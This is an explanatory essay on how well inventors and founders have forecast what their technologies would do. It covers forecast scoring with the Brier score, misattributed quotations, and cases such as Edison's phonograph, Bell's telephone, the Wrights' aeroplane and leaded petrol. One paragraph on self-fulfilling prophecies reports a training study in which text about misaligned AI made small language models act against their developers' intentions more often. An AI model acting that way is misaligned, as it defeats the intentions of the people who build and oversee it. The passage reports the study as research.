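# How well inventors and founders foresee what their technologies will do

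## What counts as an originator's forecast and how it can be judged

Investors, officials and journalists have long asked the creators of new technologies what their work will lead to, assuming that the creators know best. Today they especially ask the developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models) publish forecasts of what their systems will be able to do, which jobs will change and what harm may follow. Past forecasts by inventors can help show how much weight these deserve, since many of the outcomes are now known. But past forecasts are hard to judge fairly, because it is not always clear who counts as the inventor or exactly what the inventor predicted, and the predictions people still remember are an unrepresentative sample of those made.

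### Originators and outsiders

An originator is a person or organisation that invented, founded or first built a technology. An outsider is anyone who forecast the same technology without having built it, such as a rival, a scientist in another field, a critic or a professional forecaster. Most people are clearly one or the other, but the American electrical inventor Elisha Gray is hard to classify.

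On 14 February 1876 the US Patent Office received two descriptions of a device for sending speech by wire. Alexander Graham Bell's patent application arrived a few hours before Elisha Gray's caveat, a formal notice of an invention still in development. Gray was much more experienced than Bell, as Hounshell (1980) recounts in *Two Paths to the Telephone*. He had held electrical patents since 1867, had helped to build the country's leading maker of electrical apparatus, and had concluded by January 1875 that a fairly simple device could carry the human voice. But in October 1875 he told his patent attorney that the talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present", because telegraph companies could do more business over a line by methods they already used. He watched Bell demonstrate a working telephone in June 1876 and still expected its commercial value to be limited. Gray and his backer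 had set their hopes on the multiplex telegraph, which would send many messages over one wire at once.

That mistake is hard to classify as an originator's or an outsider's. Gray had an inventor's knowledge of the telephone because he had designed one. But he neither won the patent nor developed the device, which makes him a rival and therefore an outsider under the definition above. The Library of Congress's *Inventing Telephones at the Centennial* traces the very idea that the telephone had one inventor to legal claims that Bell's side made after the fact to defend a lucrative patent. Since the number of originators' errors depends on how Gray is classified, it seems best to treat him as a mixed case and not base any conclusion on him.

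Former employees raise the same difficulty, because they know a frontier developer from the inside but no longer work there. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, notes that he worked at OpenAI until he resigned in 2024. He then led the writing of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI development.

### Four kinds of forecast

Originators make four kinds of forecast, often in the same statement. A capability forecast concerns what a technology will be able to do, and by when. A use forecast concerns what people will use it for, and how widely. An effect forecast concerns what it will do to work, war, health or society. A risk forecast concerns the harm it may cause, and includes any promise that it will cause none.

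An essay that Kokotajlo published in August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, contains all four kinds of forecast. He predicted that by 2025 AI agents would browse the internet and run on their own for long periods (capability). He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026 (use), but did not expect AI to have added to economic growth by then (effect). He also predicted that AI-made propaganda would spread on a large scale from 2024, until rival political camps used separate technical systems (risk).

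Collier (2026) reviewed the essay with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo counted his prediction about agents as a success, although he had expected developers to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, and they used coding, mathematics and web research instead. His figure for chatbot users was too low. He thought his prediction about propaganda had basically missed, though he was unsure how much propaganda goes unseen. Collier calls the predictions "frighteningly accurate", which is fair for the capabilities but much less so for the propaganda. A single overall verdict would hide this difference, which matters because studies of large sets of forecasts have found effects harder to foresee than technical change.

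### What makes a forecast scorable

Forecasts can be scored only if they have explicit probabilities, well-defined outcomes and definite time frames, as Tetlock (2015), a psychologist who co-led the multi-year Good Judgment Project forecasting study, explained in *Edge Master Class 2015*. Most past forecasts lack at least one of these. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019), writing for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, tried to find out how accurate forecasts ten or more years ahead had been. He could learn little, largely because of how the forecasts were worded.

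Some forecasts were specific enough to judge. One from 1977 put the average fuel efficiency of American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon, which anyone can check against the statistics. Others were too vague. A 1964 forecast was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but nobody stated how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Another from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Depending on how that phrase is interpreted, a good chess program is enough to satisfy it, or nothing built in the twentieth century is.

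Stated probabilities are even rarer. Suppose half of a forecaster's predictions come true. She judged her own knowledge well if she gave each one a 50% chance, but she was badly overconfident if she gave each one 90%. If she wrote only "likely" or "possibly", readers can't tell whether she was overconfident.

Loosely worded predictions also leave much to the grader's judgment, so a forecaster's own account of his record is not enough. The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions came true. His admirer Peter Diamandis broke that figure down as 115 correct out of 147, plus 12 "essentially correct" ones that were a year or two off. Luu, a software engineer, graded the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and arrived at 7%.

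### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In Kolassa's illustration of 64 predictions, the forecaster gave 12 events a 75% chance and 9 of them happened, which is perfect calibration. The forecaster called 8 other events impossible, but 2 of them happened.

Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a person who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated and will never help anyone decide about an umbrella. A measure that also gives credit for telling the wet days from the dry ones comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its simplest form, it takes the probability *p* that the forecaster gave to each event, sets *x* to 1 if the event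 happened and 0 if it did not, and averages the squared differences over all *n* events:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × the sum of (*p* − *x*)²

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Suppose an inventor and a critic each give probabilities for three events in the five years after a device's invention, and all three happen: the device goes on sale, a million people buy it, and it causes a serious accident.

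| Event | Happened? | Inventor | Squared error | Critic | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The device goes on sale | Yes (1) | 0.9 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | 0.7 | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| A million people buy it | Yes (1) | 0.9 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | 0.7 | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| It causes no serious accident | No (0) | 0.9 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 | 0.4 | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 |
| Brier score | | | 0.83 / 3 = 0.277 | | 0.34 / 3 = 0.113 |

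The inventor did better than the critic on two events out of three and still has the worse score, because a confident miss costs so much. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25 and beaten the inventor. (Three events are of course far too few to settle who is the better forecaster.)

Exaggerating does not improve the expected score either. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance, and states 70%, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Stating 100% raises the expected score to 0.30, and stating 50% raises it to 0.25. In general, if the forecaster believes *p* and states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Brier wanted this property because he had seen weather forecasters hedge to suit the scoring system. His own data also showed that forecasters needed such a score,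 because in a series of 85 forecasts, rain followed only about half of those that put its chance at 80% or more.

Brier's original formula adds the errors for an event happening and not happening, which doubles every score and gives a scale from 0 to 2 that published scores often use. On this scale, someone who is 80% confident and right 80% of the time scores 0.32, and someone who is 93% confident and right 93% of the time scores about 0.13. According to AI Impacts in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the second score is close to that of the best superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

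A score means little without something to compare it with, because some questions are easy. The usual comparison is with the base rate, which is how often something happens across a class of similar cases. Brier's paper includes ten actual rain forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, where lower is better. Forecasting a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster had skill. Past inventors hardly ever stated probabilities, so nobody can score their forecasts this way. A coarser comparison is still possible between what the originator expected, what an outsider expected at about the same time, and what happened.

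### Famous failures, some of them invented

Popular lists of bad predictions cannot show that experts usually get the future wrong, because the compilers count the failures without counting all the forecasts. Fifty absurd forecasts out of sixty would mean something very different from fifty out of ten thousand. Compilers also favor forecasts that are funny. Muehlhauser noticed that writers on both sides of the argument over long-range forecasting choose examples selectively. Those who think it feasible list a few prescient forecasts, and those who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly.

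Luu tried to avoid this bias by starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists rather than choosing the forecasters himself. All of them had poor records. For comparison, he had to add people he remembered as having forecast well, and he acknowledged that this brought the bias back.

Another problem is that some of the best-known failed predictions were never made. Charles Duell, commissioner of the US Patent Office, is said to have declared in 1899 that "Everything that can be invented has been invented." Gizmodo's *7 Famous Quotes About the Future That Are Actually Fake* ranks this as perhaps the most popular failed prediction of the age. Sass (1989), a retired General Electric librarian, traced the remark in *A Patently False Patent Myth*. It had appeared in 1985 in full-page magazine advertisements for the TRW Corporation, whose advertising manager referred Sass to two books when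 he asked for the source. *The Experts Speak*, a 1984 compendium, printed the sentence as part of Duell's 1899 report and cited the other book, from 1981, which gave no source. Sass then read the report, in which Duell recorded growth from 435 patents in 1837 to 25,527 in 1899 and asked Congress for help in improving the patent system.

The legend is older than Duell's part in it. An earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, wrote in 1843 that the progress of the arts seemed to "presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end", but this was a rhetorical flourish, and in the same report he planned for more patents. In *Anecdote Origin*, the quotation researcher O'Toole (2023) describes the earliest close match for the story, found in an 1883 journal. In that version, an unnamed examiner had resigned some forty years earlier to paint portraits. The exact words appear in a joke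 in *Punch's Almanack for 1899*, which Popik reproduces in *Everything that can be invented has been invented*. In it, an office boy tells a visitor that nobody needs a clerk to examine patents any more. It is unclear how the joke became attached to Duell, though the matching year may point to a connection.

Even if the remark were genuine, it would not be evidence of how well originators forecast, because Duell was an official who had built none of the technologies in question. The compendia mix inventors with politicians, rivals and journalists. A quotation is worth using only if somebody can trace it to its first printing and the speaker's connection to the technology is clear.

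### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Another difficulty is that a forecast can affect whether it comes true. The sociologist Merton (1948) gave the standard account of this in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. He imagined a sound bank in 1932. A false rumour that it is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make the bank fail. Merton observed that the prophet will then cite the course of events as proof that he was right all along. A footnote describes the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that prevents the predicted event.

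An originator's forecast can help cause or prevent what it predicts. A confident forecast of a technology's capabilities can attract the money and engineers that bring them about, and the forecaster then gets credit for foresight when the success was partly due to salesmanship. Risk forecasts tend to work the other way. If an inventor warns of a danger, others take precautions and no disaster follows, the warning may have been mistaken or it may have worked. To judge which, one has to find out whether anyone changed their practice because of the warning, and what happened where nobody did.

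Merton thought predictions could influence their own outcomes only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. Language models complicate this distinction because they learn from what people write, including what people write about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on varying amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, made the models misbehave noticeably more. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later stages of training weakened both effects without removing them. The models were small by current standards, so the size of the effect in frontier systems is uncertain, but it seems that a widely repeated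 forecast about AI could help shape the systems it describes.

### Why consequences are hard to foresee

Merton had taken up the wider problem twelve years earlier, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). He asked why deliberate actions so often have results that nobody intended. One obvious cause was ignorance, since people must act before they know enough and lack the time to find out more. Another was error, above all the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again. A third was what he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", where someone wants the intended result so much that he does not consider the others. Basic values can have the same effect, when people feel bound to act in a certain way whatever follows. Finally, a prediction can defeat itself, as when Marx's forecast of ever-deeper poverty among workers encouraged them to organise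 and so slowed the process.

Merton was writing about social action in general. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty for technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. As he wrote in a sentence reprinted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the consequences are apparent, control has become slow and costly. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that control becomes harder because people and institutions arrange their affairs around the technology, and those with an interest in its continuing then obstruct efforts to control it.

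Originators' forecasts carry most influence in the early period, when there is least to base them on. Collingridge did not rule out useful knowledge at that stage, so there can still be a point in comparing forecasters. As Genus and Stirling read him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, the knowledge that prevents big mistakes may come from a class of similar decisions, even when nobody yet has experience of the technology itself. This is close to reasoning from a base rate. He advised relying less on foresight and more on keeping technologies correctable, for instance by keeping several options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones.

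### The choice of cases

Nine technologies allow a reasonably fair comparison between originators and outsiders: the phonograph, the telephone, the aeroplane, leaded petrol, nuclear energy, genetic engineering, the integrated circuit, the internet and early AI. For each, an originator left a recorded forecast, at least one outsider made a comparable one, and enough has happened since to check both at least in part. The set deliberately includes both successful and failed forecasts, so the share of failures among the nine is not an estimate of how often originators err. The cases can show which kinds of forecast went wrong and what the people who did better knew at the time.

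## The phonograph, the telephone and the aeroplane

Thomas Edison, Alexander Graham Bell and the Wright brothers left records of what they expected from their inventions. Bell described the telephone network much as it later developed. Edison named almost every use the phonograph would have, but picked the wrong one as the most important. The Wrights at first thought human flight was decades away, and after achieving it they expected the aeroplane to prevent wars.

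### Edison's list

Edison built his first phonograph in 1877. As the user spoke into a mouthpiece, a vibrating plate moved a point that pressed the pattern of the voice into tinfoil wrapped around a turning cylinder. When a point passed over the groove again, it made a plate vibrate and reproduced the speech. In *The Phonograph and its Future*, in the *North American Review* of May–June 1878, Edison discussed only "the actual and the probable" and left the merely possible to the newspapers. The table follows his order.

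| Use | What Edison expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | People would post spoken letters on sheets of foil | Rare until voice messages, a century later |
| Dictation | Businessmen, and witnesses in court, would speak into the machine | Came true as a modest office trade |
| Books | Readers would record books for the blind, the sick and the busy | Came true, but only from the 1930s on any scale |
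| Education | Children would learn spelling and elocution from it | Partly true, mainly for language courses |
| Music | A friend's song in the morning would entertain guests in the evening | Became the main use, with professional performers |
| Family record | It would "outrank the photograph" in preserving the dying and the great | Photographs stayed far more common |
| Phonographic books | One ten-inch metal plate would hold 40,000 words | Not on his machines |
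| Musical boxes | A singer's own voice would replace the mechanical tune | Came true |
| Toys | Talking dolls would be ready for Christmas 1878 | His doll went on sale in 1890 and soon failed |
| Clocks | Clocks would call people to lunch and send lovers home | A novelty |
| Advertising | (He gave no details) | Came true |
| Speeches | Later generations would hear great statesmen | Came true |
| Telephone recording | Businessmen would prefer the telephone because it kept a record | Common only much later, and seldom the reason for calling |

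Edison's list predicted the uses of sound recording well, and people have eventually used it for all thirteen. But he misjudged which use would be most important. He called letter-writing and other dictation the "main utility" of the phonograph and designed the standard machine around it. He thought the phonograph would "undoubtedly" be used a good deal for music, but he wrote only four sentences on the subject, and the performer he had in mind there was a visiting friend. He came closer to the later record business in his entry on musical boxes, where he imagined reproducing the voice of the soprano Adelina Patti.

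Many modern accounts print a different list. History of Information's *Edison Describes Future Uses for his Phonograph*, for example, dates a numbered list of uses to June 1878, but the numbers and wording come from Edison's June 1888 article, *The Perfected Phonograph*. There he summarised his earlier forecasts as ten items, moving music up from fifth place to fourth and dropping advertising. He also declared the predictions "now verified", meaning only that his new machine was ready to carry them out. Even this claim was too generous, like the 86% Kurzweil gave his own predictions. In 1878 Edison had calculated that a sheet of foil would hold about 40,000 words, but the standard wax cylinder of 1888 held 800 to 1,000.

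### Why dictation, and why music won

Edison had good reasons for choosing dictation. He came upon the phonograph while working on a device to repeat telegraph messages, and the telegraph's customers were largely businesses. Managers already dictated their letters to clerks. He argued that a phonograph would let them do without the clerk, keep their correspondence private and dictate at home. The saving was easy to explain to a buyer, while nobody yet knew what people would pay for recorded songs.

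The limits of the tinfoil phonograph probably influenced Edison too, since he seems to have judged the market by what the machine already did well. His assistants could write down every word of a recorded newspaper column they had never seen. The only noticeable loss, he reported, was in "the quality of the utterance", which he called "a non-essential in the practical application of the apparatus". Sound quality is essential to a song, though not to a business letter.

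The electric light then took up most of his time. When he returned to the phonograph, the businessman Jesse Lippincott set up the North American Phonograph Company in 1888 to lease machines to offices through local firms. The trade was disappointing, because the machines were unreliable and had to displace stenographers who already did the job well. In November 1889 Louis Glass, the manager of one of the local firms, put coin-operated phonographs in a San Francisco saloon, where customers paid a nickel to hear a recording. The machines made money, and other local firms copied him. In April 1892 the North American company issued its first bulletin of musical records, which survives in a volume of *The Phonogram*, the official journal of the phonograph companies. The journal's October issue still carried an article titled "Dictators and Dictation".

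Music had commercial advantages over office use that Edison's list did not mention. An office needed one machine and could use each cylinder for fifteen or twenty successive recordings. A listener who liked one song would come back for another, and did not have to learn how to make a recording.

Edison disliked the coin machines at first because he feared customers would take the phonograph for a toy. But in 1896 he founded the National Phonograph Company to sell machines and records for the home, and he ran a large music business for the next three decades. His company went on making dictating machines after he left the music business in 1929, so there was a real market for dictation, though a much smaller one than he had expected.

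It is unclear whether outsiders ranked the uses any better. The Chicago Tribune's *The Future of the Phonograph*, published on 1 May 1878, treated Edison's article as an official statement, after a season in which the press had speculated to "the verge of the wildest imaginings". A later magazine writer, in an article that Bunk reproduces, expected the perfected phonograph to do away with letter-writing and to supply books, music and plays at almost no cost. These are much the same uses that Edison listed, but unranked. Edison's 1888 article described the coming record trade better. He imagined a person alone at home ordering a supply of cylinders with songs, piano pieces and short stories, and called the variety of entertainment "practically unlimited". He did not yet see that this would be the phonograph's main business.

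### Bell's network of wires

In March 1878 Bell was in London, trying to interest British investors in the telephone. His prospectus, a letter addressed "To the capitalists of the Electric Telephone Company", compares a telephone network to the gas and water pipes of a large city, where mains under the streets connect to each building through side pipes. Telephone cables, Bell wrote, could run underground or overhead and branch in the same way to houses, shops and factories. All the wires would meet at a central office, where an employee would join any two on request. The company could charge a yearly rent, or time each connection and send a bill. Later, wires would link the central offices of different cities, so that people in distant parts of the country could talk to each other.

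Bell admitted the plan was impracticable at the time, but said he firmly believed it would come about. He advised the investors to keep the final goal in mind when they arranged the first small installations. The plan is hard to fault as a forecast of use, because the subscribers, switching, charges and long-distance lines it describes all came into use.

Bell had precedents for this forecast, however. A commercial exchange with 21 subscribers had opened in New Haven, Connecticut, two months earlier, and telegraph companies had been switching messages between lines for years. Bell's contribution was to foresee that a service then connecting a few local businesses would spread to ordinary homes and across the country.

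Edison foresaw much the same thing. At the end of his 1878 article, he described a telegraph company of the near future whose staff would connect subscriber No. 923 in New York with subscriber No. 1001 in Boston for a private three-minute talk. He had not invented the telephone, but he was not a neutral observer, since he had developed a transmitter for it. He wrongly thought that the telephone needed the phonograph. He believed that without a record of what the speakers had said, it would be good only for "simple conversational chit-chat" and minor business, and he underestimated the demand for both.

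### The sceptics

At first, many people doubted that the telephone worked. "The Building of the Business", a chapter in Herbert Casson's 1910 history of the telephone, describes newspaper editors who suspected a trick and called Bell's assistant, Thomas Watson, "the supposititious Watson". Demonstrations ended these doubts, but the objection that few people needed a telephone lasted longer.

In 1879 William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee that he thought reports of the telephone's use in America were somewhat exaggerated. He said American conditions made such instruments more necessary, whereas Britain had plenty of messengers and errand boys. He had a telephone in his own office, but mostly for show. The shorter version in quotation lists, in which the Americans need the telephone "but we do not", looks like a condensation of this testimony.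 Preece knew the device well and had brought a pair of telephones back from America in 1877. But he compared it with the cheapest existing way of carrying a message, and did not consider that people might hold conversations for which they would never have sent a boy. His employer also ran the country's telegraphs, with which the telephone would compete.

The American telegraph company Western Union has a worse reputation. According to the usual story, Bell's backer Gardiner Hubbard offered it the telephone patents for $100,000 in 1876 or 1877, and its president, William Orton, turned him down. In Casson's account, Orton asked what use the company could make of "an electrical toy". The offer is plausible. In his 1879 *Report from Gardiner Greene Hubbard to the Stockholders and Directors*, Hubbard wrote that the patents had been the original association's only capital, so selling them would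 have meant selling the whole venture. But the story seems to rest on recollections from decades later, chiefly Watson's, and Casson gave no source for the remark about the toy. A widely circulated memorandum, supposedly internal to the company, that dismisses the telephone as having "too many shortcomings" is almost certainly a later invention, and nobody has produced the original.

Western Union's actions are much better documented. Before the end of 1877 it had set up its own telephone company, using patents by Edison and Elisha Gray. The Bell company sued, and the *Thomas A. Edison Papers* include correspondence from 1879 about the litigation. The two companies settled that November, and Western Union left the telephone business in return for a share of the Bell company's rental income. If Orton did refuse Bell's patents, his company changed its mind about the telephone within about a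 year. Western Union already had thousands of telephones in service when it settled, so leaving the business may have been a costlier mistake than refusing the patents.

Even people inside the telephone business disagreed about its future. In 1879 Theodore Vail, the Bell company's general manager, told his agents of a plan to connect cities in a "grand telephonic system". According to Casson's *The Expansion of the Business*, most telephone men dismissed this as talk because they saw no future beyond short-distance service. Vail had previously run the railway mail service, and he believed the country needed something faster than the post or the telegraph.

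### Pool's study of telephone forecasts

The American political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool examined such predictions systematically in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983). He and his students gathered forecasts from the telephone's early decades, including forecasts of its effects on cities and social life, and compared them with later events. They also studied the methods of the successful forecasters. The men who built the telephone business, above all Bell, Hubbard and Vail, forecast well. Pool's explanation was that they considered what the device could do together with what a service would cost and who would pay for it. An engineer who considered only the technology could forecast worse than they did, even if he knew more about electricity.

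The explanation fits Preece and Gray. But Pool chose a technology that succeeded, and any optimist about the telephone in 1878 was bound to look good a century later. The phonograph's early promoters also thought hard about markets, and a study of them would have been less flattering. Vail had the power to build the long-distance lines he predicted, so his success was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense, and no one can say how much of it was foresight.

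### When would people fly?

In a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, Wilbur Wright confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville "that men would not fly for 50 years". He said the mistake had shocked him so much that he had refrained from prediction ever since. Aviation Quotations' *Great Aviation Quotes* reprints the passage and another remark, which it dates to the same occasion. In that remark, Wilbur said the future of aviation was certain to be "magnificent".

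He was recalling a conversation from seven years before, while accepting a medal, when modesty came easily. But the brothers' own account of their work makes the pessimism believable. In *The Wright Brothers Aeroplane* (Wright and Wright, 1908), they explained that they built their 1901 glider from the standard tables of air pressure, and it lifted far less than they had calculated. Adding a fixed vertical vane made the machine dangerous. They concluded that everyone in the field was "simply groping in the dark".

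They then discarded the tables and made their own. They built two testing machines and measured nearly fifty wing surfaces at angles from 0 to 45 degrees. In September and October 1902 they made almost a thousand glides with a new machine, some of them over 600 feet long. On 17 December 1903 their powered aeroplane flew four times, first for 12 seconds and finally for 59 seconds over 852 feet. Wilbur's forecast had failed because he mistook an error in the published data, which the brothers corrected within months, for a sign of how hard the problem was.

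The novelist H. G. Wells, who had built no aircraft, made almost the same forecast as Wilbur Wright. In *Anticipations* (1901), he wrote that a successful aeroplane would fly and return safely long before 2000, and very probably before 1950. Being one of the world's leading experimenters does not seem to have helped Wilbur predict the date in 1901. A year later, the Wrights would surely have made a better forecast than any outsider, because they had results that few others knew about.

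Simon Newcomb, one of the most respected American astronomers of the time, was more pessimistic than either. His main argument in *Is the Airship Coming?* (September 1901) was about scale. If a builder doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight rises eightfold but its wing surface only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice the weight. Newcomb concluded that the first successful machine would be the smallest possible one, built by a watchmaker and carrying "nothing heavier than an insect", and that carrying a man would require some new metal or new force.

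The scaling law is correct. The Wrights had met it as boys, when they built larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter and found that the larger ones flew worse. But the law alone sets no maximum size. Lift also rises with the square of the speed, so the doubled machine can stay up if it flies about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2), provided that its engine is strong and light enough. Newcomb gave very few of the numbers needed to judge whether such an engine and frame were possible. He imagined a wing made from a stiff metal sheet twenty metres square, whereas the Wrights stretched cloth over two wooden wings and braced them against each other.

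On 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the first flight, Newcomb raised another objection in the *Independent*, reproduced in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024). He wrote that an aeroplane stays up only by its speed, and asked how the pilot could ever stop without falling "a dead mass". He doubted that any inventor had a workable answer even on paper. His physics was sound, but he did not know that experimenters were already landing by gliding. The Wrights had landed hundreds of times without an engine, and their pilots later switched off the motor while still high and glided down.

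Newcomb also doubted that the aeroplane would be useful. He could hardly conceive that a Bostonian would reach New York more quickly or cheaply by air than by rail. Orville Wright, its co-inventor, was not much more hopeful. As he left to join Wilbur in Europe, he thought the aeroplane would never do much passenger business, according to a newspaper summary of his views reprinted in Northeastern NC Stories' *Aeroplane's Limitations as Seen by an Expert* (2020). By 1911 the American aviator Harry Atwood had flown from St. Louis to New York in stages, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled Newcomb's supposed proof that long flights were impossible. Passenger airlines took longer to arrive, so Orville's forecast would have looked sensible for many years.

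### The aeroplane and war

The Wrights' best-known mistake was about war. In a letter of 21 June 1917, Orville wrote that he and Wilbur had expected their invention to "make further wars practically impossible", and that a French peace society had given them medals for the same reason. *How Airplanes Would Make War Impossible* (Discerning History, 2015) quotes the letter from the Wrights' published papers.

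He reasoned that aircraft would let each side watch the other's armies, so no country could win by a surprise attack. A war between equals would then become a matter of wearing the enemy out. He expected governments to realise this and stay at peace.

Orville wrote the letter in 1917, fourteen years after the first flight, when he had reason to stress his good intentions. In earlier letters, the brothers offered the aeroplane to armies. *The First Airplane Offer* (Air & Space Forces Association, 2002) recounts that they wrote to their congressman in January 1905 about selling it to the US government, and that the War Department took the letter for the work of a crank. That May their friend and adviser Octave Chanute, in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, congratulated Wilbur on being ready to supply a machine "for use in war at once". In April 1908 the brothers recommended their two-seater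 to the British War Office for "military scouting", in a letter transcribed in The National Archives' *Wright Brothers 1908*. These offers are consistent with Orville's 1917 letter, which held that scouting would keep the peace, but the evidence that the brothers hoped for this comes mostly from later.

The military part of the theory held up well. Aerial observation proved useful within weeks of the outbreak of war in 1914. 1914-1918-Online's *Air Warfare* (2018) records that the British commander, Sir John French, praised his flyers in his first published dispatch, and that the French commander, Joffre, praised his own on 10 September. Talbot, in a book written during the war, judged that aircraft had "shorn the unexpected attack of half its terrors". The war on the western front then became the struggle of exhaustion that Orville had described, but he had wrongly assumed that governments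 would foresee this and refrain from fighting.

The Wright brothers also did not foresee large-scale air combat. In a 1923 radio message quoted by Today in Science History, Orville said that in 1903 even the wildest imagination would not have pictured thousands of aeroplanes in deadly combat within fifteen years. In an April 1917 interview, HistoryNet reports, he still thought that the aeroplane would have "a tendency to make war impossible". That July, Sunday Magazine's *Orville Wright Says 10,000 Airplanes Would End the War Within Ten Weeks* (1917) reported his forecast that a large American air fleet would bring a quick victory. The United States never had close to 10,000 aeroplanes at the front, so his forecast was never tested. By August 1946 he had lost confidence. "I once thought the aeroplane would end wars", he wrote in a letter quoted by Mayday Magazine, and he now wondered whether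 even the aeroplane and the atomic bomb together could do it.

Victor Hugo had already speculated in 1862 that aircraft would abolish borders and with them war, so the idea did not come from the Wrights' engineering knowledge. Inventors of weapons had similar hopes. Richard Gatling wrote in 1877 that he had expected his rapid-firing gun to let one man do the work of a hundred, which would make large armies unnecessary and save soldiers from battle and disease. Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, told the peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner that his factories might end war sooner than her congresses, because nations would disband their troops once two armies could destroy each other in a second.

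Wells came to the opposite conclusion in *The War in the Air* (1908), which he wrote in 1907, before most people had seen an aeroplane. In the novel, German airships bomb the Brooklyn Bridge, Wall Street and City Hall, and New York surrenders within hours. But the fleet cannot occupy the city, and its furious inhabitants refuse to accept defeat.

*The War in the Air* then explains why such a war would be "at once enormously destructive and entirely indecisive". In earlier wars the winner's own towns were safe behind a front, but there is no front in the air. If side A hovers over B's capital and threatens to bomb it, B can reply that three of its raiders are already bombing A's largest manufacturing city. If A then destroys the capital, B builds more airships in the ruins. Neither side can disarm the other because small craft are easy to hide, and the war draws in civilians everywhere.

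Much of this happened in the Second World War. Both sides bombed cities, and years of bombing did not by itself end the war in Europe. Wells also got a good deal wrong. He gave airships a bigger role than aeroplanes, supposed that factories could build them in weeks, and had the world's economy collapse within a fortnight. The preface to a 1917 reprint concedes that the book is weak on anti-aircraft guns and neglects submarines.

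Wells also wrote many novels, and a novel doesn't state how likely its events are. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports Paul Crabtree's finding that about 80% of the dozens of predictions in *Anticipations* were at least partly right. That is impressive, but deciding what counts as partly right takes a lot of judgment. Wells also got a major prediction wrong in the title of his 1914 book, *The War That Will End War*. His advantage over the Wrights in 1907 was that he worked out how each side would respond to the other's attacks, while they assumed that governments would reach sensible conclusions.

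### Why Bell did better

Bell was probably no wiser than Edison, who described a switched telephone network within weeks of Bell, but Bell had an easier question. The telegraph had already shown that people would pay to communicate at a distance, and gas and water companies had shown how to connect a city's buildings to a common supply. The telephone also had one obvious use, so Bell had to judge only how far it would spread. His company could then build what he had described.

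Edison had to choose among a dozen uses for the phonograph before anyone had paid for any of them, and he chose the one that suited the customers he knew and the crude machine he had. The hope that the aeroplane would bring peace depended on governments acting against their habits, and the Wrights could not predict that from their knowledge of wings and propellers.

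## Leaded petrol and the dispute over its safety in 1925

In the early 1920s General Motors researchers found that a lead compound made petrol engines run better. Doctors wanted to know whether the exhaust would poison the public, so the company had to make a kind of forecast that Edison and Bell never faced. It said the exhaust would not. Specialists in lead poisoning disagreed while the product was still new, and both sides put their evidence on record at a conference in May 1925.

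### Knock and its cures

In a petrol engine, a piston compresses a mixture of fuel and air, and a spark ignites it. Higher compression gets more work out of each litre of fuel. Beyond a certain point, however, some of the mixture ignites by itself before the flame reaches it and burns too fast. The driver hears a metallic knock, and the engine loses power and may be damaged. Knock therefore limited how efficient a car could be.

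Charles Kettering, later General Motors' head of research, and his assistant Thomas Midgley began working on engine knock in 1916. In *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, Kovarik (1994) reconstructed their search from company files. Kettering thought a red dye might help the fuel absorb heat, but the laboratory had none that day, so a chemist offered iodine. The iodine reduced the knock, but red dye did nothing when they found some and tried it. Iodine was too expensive and corrosive to sell, and aniline, which they tried in 1919, smelled terrible. In 1921 Midgley started testing elements by their place in the periodic table, and the results pointed towards the heavy ones. On 9 December a sample of tetraethyl lead, a liquid in which each lead atom carries four ethyl groups, stopped the knock in the test engine. One part in about 1,300 parts of petrol was enough.

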